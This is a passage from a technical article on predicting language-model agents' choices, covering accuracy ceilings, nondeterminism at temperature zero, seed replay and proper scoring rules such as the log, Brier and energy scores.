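The last term is an average of entropies, none of which can be negative, so H(Y) is at most H(R). Suppose the model that sometimes misspells the capital of Scotland writes "Edinburgh" 50% of the time, "Edinborough" 20% of the time and "Glasgow" 30% of the time. These three outcomes have an entropy of 1.49 bits and a ceiling of 50%. Treating the two spellings as one outcome lowers the entropy to 0.88 bits and raises the ceiling to 70%. The difference of 0.60 bits is the uncertainty about the spelling, which is 0.863 bits in the 70% of runs that name Edinburgh in either spelling.

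Two ceilings are comparable only if they are based on the same set of possible outcomes. A researcher can make a predictor look more accurate by merging outcomes. If every text counts as the same outcome, any predictor scores 100%.

Free-text answers have to be grouped by meaning. A common automatic method comes from semantic entropy, a technique for flagging answers that a model may have made up. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) credits the original detector to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024). The method samples several answers to a question and compares each new answer with a representative of each existing group. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, checks the pair in both directions. If each implies the other, the new answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one. Semantic entropy is the entropy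 of the distribution over these groups. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that the method uses groups because uncertainty measured over tokens mixes uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing.

The grouping can also be wrong. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that automatic methods agreed with a human rater on 79% to 89% of pairs of answers, depending on the method and the questions. In Larsen's study, two judge models gave the same label to 89.1% of the answers that both judged. For the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that received different labels in different runs was 32% with one judge and 27.3% with the other.

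The proof that grouping cannot raise entropy assumes that the same text always gets the same label. A judge that is itself a sampled language model can label the same text differently on two occasions, which adds randomness that the agent did not produce. Qwen 2.5 7B appeared to change its decision at temperature zero on 81 requests, and Larsen found that the judge alone caused the apparent change in at least 9 of them. A predictor that reads only the agent's activations cannot predict the judge's errors, so they lower its accuracy ceiling.

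### Replaying a run from its seed

So far the predictor has lacked the seed of the sampler's pseudo-random generator. Hydari and Iqbal show that a predictor with the seed can reproduce a sampled run exactly. Suppose two copies of a model have the same weights, prompt, sampling settings and generator state, and that the same input always produces the same scores. Both copies compute the same probabilities for the first token, and both generators supply the same number u, so both copies pick the same token. Their text and generator states still match, so the same argument applies to each later token. The ceiling for a predictor that has the second copy is therefore 100% at any temperature, even for the exact text.

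The sampler's randomness is thus irreducible only relative to what the predictor knows. Formally, one replaces the activations a in the ceiling formula with the activations together with whatever else the predictor has learned. Extra information can't lower the ceiling, because the predictor is free to ignore it. Partial information may raise it partway. Take the 70/30 agent that first writes a reason about cost or speed. A predictor that knew only the random number behind the choice of reason would forecast A after cost and B after speed, and would be right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78%. (Waiting until the agent has written the reason gives the same gain.)

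The proof of the ceiling assumes that the predictor does not know the random number generator's state, so the 70% limit applies only to predictors without that knowledge. Someone who studies a model through another company's interface normally has no access to this state. Some providers let users set a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that the providers may promise reproducibility only as a best effort, since the system behind the interface can change.

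*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested replay as a way for customers to check that a provider runs the model it advertises. The provider generates text with a known seed. The verifier then feeds that text through its own copy of the model and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position. With three open models at T = 1, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly, far more than anyone could predict without the seed on text with real uncertainty in it. The verifier could detect a wrong seed within a few hundred tokens.

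The remaining mismatches are a bigger obstacle to forecasting than to verification. The verifier sees the provider's actual text, so one mismatch does not affect the next position. A forecaster has to generate the text itself, so after the first mismatch it is continuing a different text. If each token matched independently with probability 0.98, a replay of 300 tokens would be free of mismatches only 0.2% of the time. The forecaster might still get the decision right, for the reasons given above, but exact replay requires exactly the same arithmetic, which even the model's own operator often can't reproduce.

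### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero the model does not sample, so an ideal computer would produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common text appeared 78 times, which puts the ceiling for forecasting the exact text at about 8%, even without sampling.

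All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both versions place his birth in the same city.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme case given by Thinking Machines Lab, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The company found that the computations a language model needs to generate text do not depend on the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's parallel units finish, which many engineers had blamed for the variation. When it repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the result was exactly the same each time.

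The batch size does vary. The low-level arithmetic routines, called kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. This shifts the scores, and once a shift flips a near tie, the texts diverge. The company wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and with these all 1,000 texts were identical. The new kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 texts in a separate test with a smaller model. Developers of the serving software SGLang soon adopted the approach, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

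A busy server, like a sampler, is unpredictable relative to what the forecaster knows. Given the same requests from all its users, it would produce the same outputs, but a user who knows only their own prompt can't be sure of the output because they don't know the other requests. The activations from the prompt help little, since the batches that will affect later tokens have not formed yet.

Later measurements fill in how often this happens and how much it matters. Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, ran a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 150 questions at temperature zero and compared several ways of computing the same 128 tokens. Running a question again in exactly the same way never changed the text, in 60 attempts. Processing it in a batch of four changed the text for 69% of the questions. Adding blank padding to the prompt, which should make no difference at all, changed 68%. (In *Inference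 for Reasoning Models* (2026), a larger model's answer to a single prompt changed in a batch of 8 but not in three other batches of 32 or more, so a given change in batch size need not have any effect.)

Khan and R also recorded the gap between the top two scores at each point where two texts first diverged. In all 296 cases, the gap was at most 0.375, which at T = 1 corresponds to odds of at most 59 to 41. The typical gap over all positions was 3.12, or odds of about 23 to 1. Only about one position in nine had a gap small enough for a flip of the kind observed, but a 128-token text has many positions, and one flip is enough to make two texts diverge.

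A forecaster also can't get around the problem by calculating more accurately, because replaying a run requires making the same rounding errors as the original. Khan and R ran a high-precision copy of the model over the same texts. Its top token differed from that of the ordinary one-at-a-time computation at 34 of 5,380 positions, no fewer than for the other ways of running the model.

Decisions were much more stable than texts. About half the questions were multiple choice. Khan and R found 192 cases in which the text changed and both versions named an option, and the option differed in 2 of them. This is good evidence that most rounding differences affect only the wording, though it comes from short answers by one small model. Larsen found less stability at temperature zero, where 5% to 12% of the harmful requests, depending on the model, received different labels in different runs. Some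 of that variation is judge error, and the set included many borderline requests, where a small difference is more likely to change the label.

Rounding errors have more chances to change a model's answer when it reasons at length. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran models under 12 combinations of hardware and batch settings and let reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens. Small differences in early tokens led to different chains of thought, and Khan and R report in their summary of the result that a reasoning model's accuracy could vary by up to 9%. For such models, a 100% ceiling at temperature zero is an idealization, even when only the final answer is being forecast.

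At ordinary temperatures, rounding matters less to a forecaster without the seed. Suppose rounding shifts the gap between the two scores in the earlier single-token 70/30 choice by 0.125, the smallest step that Khan and R's model could represent for scores of typical size. The probability of A becomes 73% or 67%, depending on the direction. If shifts both ways are equally common, they nearly cancel out, and always predicting A is still right in about 70% of runs.

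## How should a forecast of probabilities be scored?

A perfect predictor of the 70/30 agent gives A a probability of exactly 70%, but accuracy measures only how often the option rated likelier occurs. Forecasts of 51%, 70% and 100% for A are therefore all right in 70% of runs. Someone deciding how much to prepare for B would act very differently depending on which forecast they believed.

A predictor can also get worse without losing much accuracy. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast the events behind questions on Polymarket, a prediction market. They found that a standard step in the training method made the model's probabilities worse but barely changed how often its top choice was right. Detecting such damage requires a score that depends on the probabilities.

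### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty, or loss, S(p, y) to a distributional forecast p when the outcome turns out to be y. (Some authors use rewards instead, which reverses the signs.) If the outcomes follow the distribution q, the expected loss is

S(p, q) = Σ q(y) S(p, y)

The rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true distribution, so that S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. These are the definitions in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, with the sign reversed. Under a strictly proper rule, forecasters minimize their expected loss only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the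 idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

Some rules fail this test, including the linear rule, whose loss is one minus the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. For the 70/30 agent, a forecast of s for A has an average loss of 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.7 − 0.4s, which is lowest at s = 1. A forecaster who knows that the probability of A is 70% would therefore minimize the average loss by forecasting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the linear rule is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

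Accuracy is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. It gives a loss of 0 if the forecast's most likely outcome occurs and 1 otherwise. If A's true probability is 70%, the true forecast has an expected loss of 0.3. No forecast has a lower expected loss, but every other forecast above 50% for A has the same one.

### The log score and the Brier score

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the surprise of the actual outcome according to the forecast:

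S(p, y) = −ln p(y)

Its expected value for the true forecast is the Shannon entropy of q. For any other forecast, the expected loss exceeds the entropy by Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)], a quantity known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To prove that the log score is strictly proper, we need to show that this divergence is above zero unless p equals q. The proof uses the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p(y)/q(y) gives

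Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)] ≥ Σ q(y) [1 − p(y)/q(y)] = Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≥ 0

The sums are over the outcomes that can occur. The last step holds because the q(y) for these outcomes add up to one and the p(y) add up to at most one. The divergence is zero only if p(y) = q(y) for every outcome.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, uses squared differences. It treats the actual outcome as having had a probability of 1 and every other outcome as having had a probability of 0, and adds up the squared errors of the forecast over all outcomes. Multiplying out the squares gives

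S(p, y) = 1 − 2p(y) + Σ p(k)²

where k runs over all outcomes. The expected loss is therefore 1 − 2 Σ q(k)p(k) + Σ p(k)². Adding and subtracting Σ q(k)² turns this into

S(p, q) = [1 − Σ q(k)²] + Σ [p(k) − q(k)]²

Only the second sum depends on the forecast, and it is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is also strictly proper. The score ranges from 0 to 2 when summed over all outcomes. For yes-or-no forecasts, some authors count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every value.

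### Loss floor and excess loss

The same split is possible for every proper rule. The expected loss is the sum of an entropy H(q), which depends only on the true distribution, and a divergence d(p, q), which is zero for the true forecast:

S(p, q) = H(q) + d(p, q)

The loss floor, H(q), is the loss that remains when the forecast equals the outcome distribution. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, describe the divergence as the "excess loss" caused by a learner's imperfect knowledge.

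| Scoring rule | Loss floor | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Shannon entropy, −Σ q ln q | Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ q ln (q/p) |
| Brier | Gini impurity, 1 − Σ q² | Squared distance, Σ (p − q)² |
| Accuracy (0 or 1) | 1 − max q | max q − q(outcome the forecast ranks first) |

The floor for accuracy is one minus the accuracy ceiling, and the floor for the Brier score is the probability that two independent runs have different outcomes. For the 70/30 agent, that probability is 0.42, so an exact copy of the agent, run once, predicts its outcome correctly 58% of the time.

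The next table gives the expected losses of several forecasts for this agent.

| Forecast for A | Accuracy | Log loss (nats) | Log excess | Brier loss | Brier excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 30% | 0.710 | 0.099 | 0.517 | 0.097 |
| 51% | 70% | 0.685 | 0.074 | 0.492 | 0.072 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.611 | 0 | 0.420 | 0 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.500 | 0.080 |
| 99% | 70% | 1.389 | 0.778 | 0.588 | 0.168 |
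| 100% | 70% | infinite | infinite | 0.600 | 0.180 |

Both rules distinguish between forecasts that have the same accuracy. They differ most on overconfident forecasts. Raising the forecast from 90% to 100% adds 0.10 to the Brier loss but makes the log loss infinite, because the agent sometimes picks B, which now has a forecast probability of 0, and ln 0 is minus infinity.

These are averages, and the worse forecast can score better on a single run. If the agent picks A, as it does in 70% of runs, the overconfident 90% forecast has a log loss of 0.105 nats and the true forecast has 0.357. If the agent picks B, the losses are 2.303 and 1.204 nats. The 90% forecast still has a 15% chance of a lower total loss over ten runs, but the chance falls below 1% over 100 runs.

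On a test with many prompts, no predictor without the random numbers can have a lower expected loss than the average of the prompts' entropies. In the test where half the prompts are 70/30 and half are 20/80, this floor is (0.42 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.37 for the Brier score and 0.556 nats for the log score.

Because the floor varies between tests, a lower loss doesn't always mean a better predictor. Suppose an agent picks A in 90% of runs and a predictor puts the probability at only 65%. Its Brier loss is 0.305, which is lower than the 0.42 of a perfect predictor for the 70/30 agent. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same situations. Subtracting the floor gives an excess loss that can be compared across tests, but researchers have to estimate a real agent's floor from repeated runs.

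### How adjustments can spoil a proper score

Small changes to a proper rule can make it improper. One common change avoids infinite log losses by treating any probability below some minimum, such as 0.001, as if it were that minimum. Ye and colleagues show that this rewards false certainty. Suppose B has a true probability of 0.0005. If B occurs, forecasting 0.0005 and forecasting zero both incur the maximum loss of −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats. If A occurs, forecasting zero for B incurs no loss, while the true forecast incurs a small one. The false forecast therefore has the lower expected loss. Forecasters can avoid infinite losses without this problem by never stating a probability of exactly zero.

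The training step that damaged the model's probabilities in the experiments by Ye and colleagues is another example. In GRPO, the training method used, the model makes a group of forecasts for the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The standard version also divides the scores by their standard deviation within the group. This division does more than change the scale, because the standard deviation depends on which outcome occurred.

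Suppose the forecasts in a group cluster around the correct 70% for A. A forecast of s has a Brier loss of 2(1 − s)² if A occurs and 2s² if B occurs. Near s = 0.7, the loss changes with s 7/3 times as fast if B occurs as if A occurs, so the group's scores are also 7/3 times as spread out. Dividing by their standard deviation therefore gives B only 3/7 of its proper weight relative to A. By Ye and colleagues' formula for large groups, training then pushes the forecasts toward 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 3/7), or about 84%. A is still the top choice, so accuracy stays at 70%, but the Brier excess is about 0.04. With other spreads, the same division can make forecasts too cautious. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation leaves the target at 70%.

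Gneiting and Raftery raise a similar objection to skill scores, which meteorologists use to compare forecasts across places and seasons. A skill score divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement that perfect foresight would bring. Such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. Subtracting the loss floor keeps a proper rule proper because the floor does not depend on the forecast.

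### Calibration and resolution

A predictor can have excess loss because it lacks information or because it states the wrong probabilities for the information it has. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition of the Brier score that helps to distinguish these two causes. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2009) extends it to every strictly proper scoring rule and any finite number of outcomes.

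To derive it, sort the runs into groups that share the same forecast p, and let π be the actual distribution of outcomes within a group. The group's average loss is H(π) + d(p, π). Now let π̄ be the base rate, the distribution of outcomes over all groups together. A forecaster who always stated the base rate would have an average loss of H(π) + d(π̄, π) in each group and H(π̄) overall. The average of H(π) therefore equals H(π̄) minus the average of d(π̄, π). Substituting this into the original forecaster's loss gives

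expected loss = H(π̄) − average d(π̄, π) + average d(p, π)

The terms on the right are the uncertainty, the resolution and the reliability. Uncertainty is the loss from always stating the base rate. Resolution is the amount by which outcomes differ between groups, so it is high if the forecasts separate prompts that lead to different behavior. Reliability is confusingly named, because a low value is good. It is zero if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that A occurs in 70% of the runs where the forecast for A is 70%, and likewise for every other forecast value.

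The table applies the decomposition to the test with equal numbers of 70/30 and 20/80 prompts, using the Brier score.

| Forecasts for A (70/30 prompts, 20/80 prompts) | Accuracy | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45% (base rate) | 55% | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 70%, 20% (true) | 75% | 0.495 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.370 |
| 100%, 0% (certain) | 75% | 0.495 | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.500 |
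| 20%, 70% (swapped) | 25% | 0.495 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.870 |

Always forecasting 45% is perfectly calibrated, since A occurs in 45% of all runs. But the forecast is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about how the prompts differ. So knowing a predictor is well calibrated means little unless we also know its resolution. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, criticizes several widely used checks on economic forecasts because they test for systematic mistakes but not for information content. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, Pohle found no signs of miscalibration in the average forecasts for inflation and growth. But forecasts for the next quarter performed much worse than forecasts for the current one, because their resolution was lower.

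The forecaster who is always certain tells the two kinds of prompt apart perfectly and has the highest possible accuracy, but its probabilities are too extreme, so its Brier loss is slightly higher than the base-rate forecaster's. A researcher with enough past runs can correct this by replacing each forecast with how often A occurred after it, which would lower the loss to 0.370. The same correction works for the swapped forecasts, despite their accuracy of 25%. It can't help the base-rate forecaster, which gives the same forecast for every prompt.

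The loss floor of 0.370 is the uncertainty minus the highest resolution that a predictor with the activations can reach. Excess loss is therefore the reliability term plus any missing resolution. The base-rate forecaster's excess of 0.125 comes entirely from missing resolution, and the certain forecaster's 0.130 comes entirely from miscalibration. Bröcker also proves that computing a new forecast from an existing one cannot increase resolution. For the log score, resolution is the mutual information between forecast and outcome, so this result is the data processing inequality again. In this test, the highest possible resolution is the 0.19 bits of information that the activations carry about the outcome.

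Ye and colleagues split the loss in a related way for forecasters that search for their own evidence. Their "information gap" is the loss from failing to find relevant evidence, and their "reporting gap" is the loss from stating the wrong probabilities given the evidence found. They swapped the evidence and the model that reads it between trained and untrained versions, and found that training had improved both the search and the reporting.

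### Outcomes that are vectors

Some outcomes are lists of numbers, such as how many tool calls an agent makes and how many files it edits. The Brier score would treat a near miss on such an outcome as no better than a wild guess. The log score works for continuous quantities if the forecast is a probability density, but forecasts often consist only of a set of sampled runs. The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced, handles these cases by using distances. As a loss, its simplest form is

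S(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution P, y is the actual outcome, and the double bars denote vector length. The first term is the average distance between the forecast's draws and the outcome. Used alone, it would favor forecasts that put all their probability on a central point, so the second term improves the score of forecasts that are more spread out. The rule is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite average distance from the origin.

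Suppose the 70/30 agent makes 2 tool calls and edits 1 file whenever it picks A, and makes 5 calls and edits 5 files whenever it picks B. The outcomes (2, 1) and (5, 5) are 5 apart. The loss floor is half the average distance between two independent runs, ½ × 0.42 × 5 = 1.05. Forecasting (2, 1) with certainty gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Forecasting the average, (2.9, 2.2), is worse, because the agent never produces that outcome. It is 1.5 away from the first outcome and 3.5 away from the second, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 2.1, twice the floor.

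If the rule used squared distances instead of distances, it would reduce to the squared error of the forecast's mean, so the average would score as well as the true distribution. Gneiting and Raftery note that this version is proper but not strictly proper.

A researcher can estimate the energy score from samples alone. Waghmare and Ziegel give an unbiased estimate, which is the average distance from the sampled forecasts to the outcome minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. The score depends on the units, so counting edited lines instead of edited files would make that count dominate the distance. If all possible outcomes are equally far apart, the energy score is a multiple of the Brier score.

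The energy score belongs to a larger family, kernel scores, which can use other measures of dissimilarity. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber, 2025) applies kernel scores to generated images, audio and text.

### Choosing between the log score and the Brier score

Every strictly proper rule gives the true probabilities the best expected score, but two such rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that even unlimited data does not resolve the disagreement. For the 70/30 agent, a forecast of 90% has a lower Brier loss than a forecast of 48% (0.500 against 0.517) but a higher log loss (0.765 nats against 0.710). Forecasts of 50% and 90% are equally far from the true 70%, so they have the same Brier loss. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that in such a pair the forecast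 with the higher entropy, here 50%, always has the lower log loss.

Scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize the same error at different probabilities. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains that the excess loss from a small error is about half the squared error times the curvature of the entropy. For two outcomes, an error of e adds a loss of 2e² under the Brier score, whatever the true probability q, and about e² / [2q(1 − q)] under the log score. The two losses are equal at q = 50%, but at q = 1% the log score's is about 25 times as large.

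The choice of scoring rule matters when forecasts guide decisions. Suppose an overseer stops an agent whenever the forecast probability of a harmful action exceeds a threshold, chosen by weighing how bad a false alarm is against how bad a missed harm is. Gneiting and Raftery describe how a proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes weights the possible thresholds. The Brier score weights them all equally, while the log score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. An overseer who would act on a 1% risk therefore has good reason to prefer the log score.

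The main criticism of the Brier score also concerns small probabilities. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that if an event has a true probability of 0.1%, a forecast of zero has a lower expected Brier loss than any forecast above 0.2%. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that this ranking is wrong, because a forecast of 0.3% is a reasonable attempt at a difficult estimate and a forecast of zero is a failure.

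Another advantage of the log score is that it is local, meaning that the loss depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. With three or more outcomes, it is essentially the only proper rule with this property, a result that Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, credit to Bernardo. Under the Brier score, two forecasts that give the actual outcome the same probability can have different losses if they spread the rest differently. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends including the log score in every evaluation, partly because its values have a direct meaning in bits. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that the total log loss over independent predictions measures how likely the forecaster considered the whole set of outcomes. Similarly, the log loss for an entire text is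 the sum of the losses for its tokens, each given the text before it.

The main argument for the Brier score is that it is bounded. A predictor's average log loss becomes infinite if even one outcome occurs that it gave zero probability, however good its other forecasts are. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* calls this a serious drawback for training human forecasters, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites the economist Reinhard Selten's criticism that the log score is too sensitive to small changes in the forecast.

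This sensitivity is a practical problem when forecasts come from counting sampled runs. An outcome with a probability of 2% is absent from a sample of 20 runs about two thirds of the time. A forecaster who uses the raw frequencies will then give it a probability of zero, and the log loss becomes infinite the first time it occurs. The same mistake adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier loss through that outcome's term, plus a similarly small amount through outcomes whose forecast probabilities are too high. The Brier score is therefore more robust for an agent that chooses among a few common options. The log score is better suited to forecasts of whole texts and to cases where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters, provided the forecaster never gives an outcome a probability of zero.

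## How can a predictor's ignorance be told apart from the sampler's randomness?

A predictor that is right half the time about an agent with two options may lack information that would improve its accuracy, or it may already be as accurate as possible. Suppose a researcher has two collections of prompts, and every run ends in A or B. In the split collection, half the prompts lead to A with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05. In the coin-flip collection, every prompt leads to A with probability 0.5.

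A predictor that can't tell the prompts apart scores 50% on both collections, because half the runs in each produce A. But the accuracy ceiling is 95% for the split collection and 50% for the coin-flip collection. By learning to read the activations, the predictor could gain 45 percentage points on the split collection, but it couldn't improve on the coin-flip collection.

Calibration can't separate a predictor's ignorance from the sampler's randomness, because a constant forecast of 50% can be perfectly calibrated in either case. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) make the same point about coins in *Experts Don't Cheat*. A calibrated predictor may give heads a probability of 50% because the coin is fair, or because it can't distinguish two coins with opposite biases.

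### Three parts of the log loss

Let h stand for all the activations up to the moment of the forecast, and Z for the summary of them that the predictor uses. Z might be the activations of one layer at one token, or a single number that a probe computes. The predictor's expected log loss then has three parts:

expected log loss = H(Y | h) + I(Y; h | Z) + average divergence of the forecast from p(Y | Z)

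This follows from grouping the prompts by Z. Within each group, the outcomes follow the distribution p(Y | Z), and the predictor gives every prompt the same forecast. As with any proper score, the group's expected loss is the entropy of that distribution plus the divergence of the forecast from it. Averaging over the groups gives H(Y | Z) plus the average divergence.

The entropy H(Y | Z) splits further into two terms. The information h adds about Y when Z is already known is defined as I(Y; h | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | h, Z). Because the predictor computes Z from h, Z adds no information once h is known, so H(Y | h, Z) = H(Y | h). Substituting this and rearranging gives H(Y | Z) = H(Y | h) + I(Y; h | Z).

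The first part is sampler randomness, which is the loss floor. The second comes from information the predictor did not read, because Z lumps together prompts that can be told apart by their activations. The third comes from information the predictor used badly, by stating probabilities that don't match how often the outcomes occur given Z. The excess loss is the sum of the second and third parts.

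The table gives the three parts for several predictors, in bits.

| Collection | Predictor | Sampler randomness | Not read | Used badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Always forecasts 50% for A | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Split | Always forecasts 80% for A | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.322 | 1.322 |
| Split | Identifies 80% of prompts, forecasts 77% or 23% | 0.286 | 0.492 | 0 | 0.778 |
| Split | Identifies 80% of prompts, forecasts 95% or 5% | 0.286 | 0.492 | 0.273 | 1.051 |
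| Split | Identifies every prompt, forecasts 95% or 5% | 0.286 | 0 | 0 | 0.286 |
| Coin-flip | Always forecasts 50% for A | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The predictors in the third and fourth rows recognize which kind of prompt they have in 80% of cases. When they predict A, A occurs with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, so both are right 77% of the time. The fourth predictor's forecasts don't account for its mistakes in recognizing prompts, so its log loss is higher than that of a predictor that reads nothing. Recalibrating it on past runs would remove the 0.273 bits in the "used badly" column. Removing the 0.492 bits would require a better Z, and only a change to the agent or its settings would alter the 0.286 bits.

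The first and last rows have the same total, so a measured loss of one bit can come entirely from the sampler's randomness or mostly from the predictor's ignorance.

Probes usually read only a small part of a model's activations. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model's final answer would be correct, using activations from two layers at one token position per reasoning step. They prove that, with unlimited data and a strictly proper loss, a probe trained this way learns to predict the average chance of success given the activations it reads. This average equals the model's actual chance of success from that point only if those activations retain everything in the text that bears on the answer.

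### Information that takes too much computation to extract

A predictor with access to every activation can still lack the outcome distribution. The last layer gives the next token's probabilities exactly, but the probability of an outcome many tokens later is a sum over too many continuations to compute.

The three-part formula fits this case poorly. If the predictor receives all the activations, Z equals h and the second part is zero, so the whole shortfall counts as information used badly, even if no computationally feasible method could use it better. The formula also implies that activations add nothing for a predictor that has the prompt and the weights, since these determine the activations. In practice activations can help, because they contain results that the predictor would otherwise have to compute itself.

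Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, address this by replacing the ideal observer with a limited one. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but they are no use to anyone who can't decrypt them. The definition starts from a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

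I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose the activations contain two features, each on or off, and all four combinations are equally common. The agent picks A with probability 0.95 if the features match and 0.05 if they differ. This is a split collection, so the features carry 0.714 bits about the pick. A linear probe adds up a separate contribution from each feature, but A occurs in half the runs whether a given feature is on or off. The best linear probe therefore always forecasts 50%, and the usable information for linear probes is zero.

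Adding a third feature that records whether the first two match raises the usable information from zero to 0.714 bits. The data processing inequality rules out such a gain for ordinary mutual information, but Xu, Zhao and colleagues show that computation can create usable information. They argue that a neural network does this when it turns raw input into features that a simple predictor can use.

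The excess loss of a predictor that sees all the activations has two parts. The first, H_V(Y | h) − H(Y | h), is the excess loss of the best predictor in the family. The second is the gap between the given predictor's loss and the best one's. For the linear probe with two features, the first part is 0.714 bits and the second is zero, so a linear probe's failure is weak evidence of a low ceiling.

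Usable information is also easier to estimate from data than Shannon's version, which is notoriously hard to estimate for inputs with many dimensions, such as activations. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that for families of limited complexity, the error of their estimate typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, the information a family can use beyond what another input already provides. This version suits tests of whether activations add anything to what a predictor can get from the text.

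Whether the sampler's numbers look random also depends on the observer's computing power. A pseudo-random generator computes all its numbers from a seed, so an observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed until one reproduced the run so far. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a "time-bounded entropy" for observers with limited computing power. Without the seed, such an observer cannot distinguish a strong generator's output from true randomness. The paper also discusses chaotic systems, whose exact state nobody can predict far ahead, though an observer can learn how often each kind of state occurs. Similarly, the text of a long language model run is unpredictable, but an observer may be able to learn the distribution of its outcomes.

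When a predictor hasn't computed an outcome's probability, running the model repeatedly and counting how often the outcome occurs is often the way to estimate it that takes the least compute. The estimate's precision depends on the number of runs, not on how many continuations are possible.

### One run per prompt or two

A researcher who runs each prompt once can't tell the split collection from the coin-flip collection by looking at the outcomes. If the prompts are drawn at random, each collection produces a series of independent results in which A and B are equally likely. A predictor that uses the activations and scores well above 50% would show that the ceiling is above 50%, but no number of failed predictors would show that the ceiling is 50%, because a better one might exist. Johnson and colleagues note that with one response per input, it is in general impossible to tell how close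 a model's probabilities are to the true ones without assumptions about the truth.

A researcher can tell the two collections apart by running each prompt twice. Two runs of the same prompt agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 in the split collection and 0.5 in the coin-flip collection. Twenty prompts are enough for a fairly reliable test. If the researcher classifies a collection as split whenever at least 15 of the 20 pairs agree, they will misclassify the coin-flip collection about 2% of the time and the split collection about 1% of the time.

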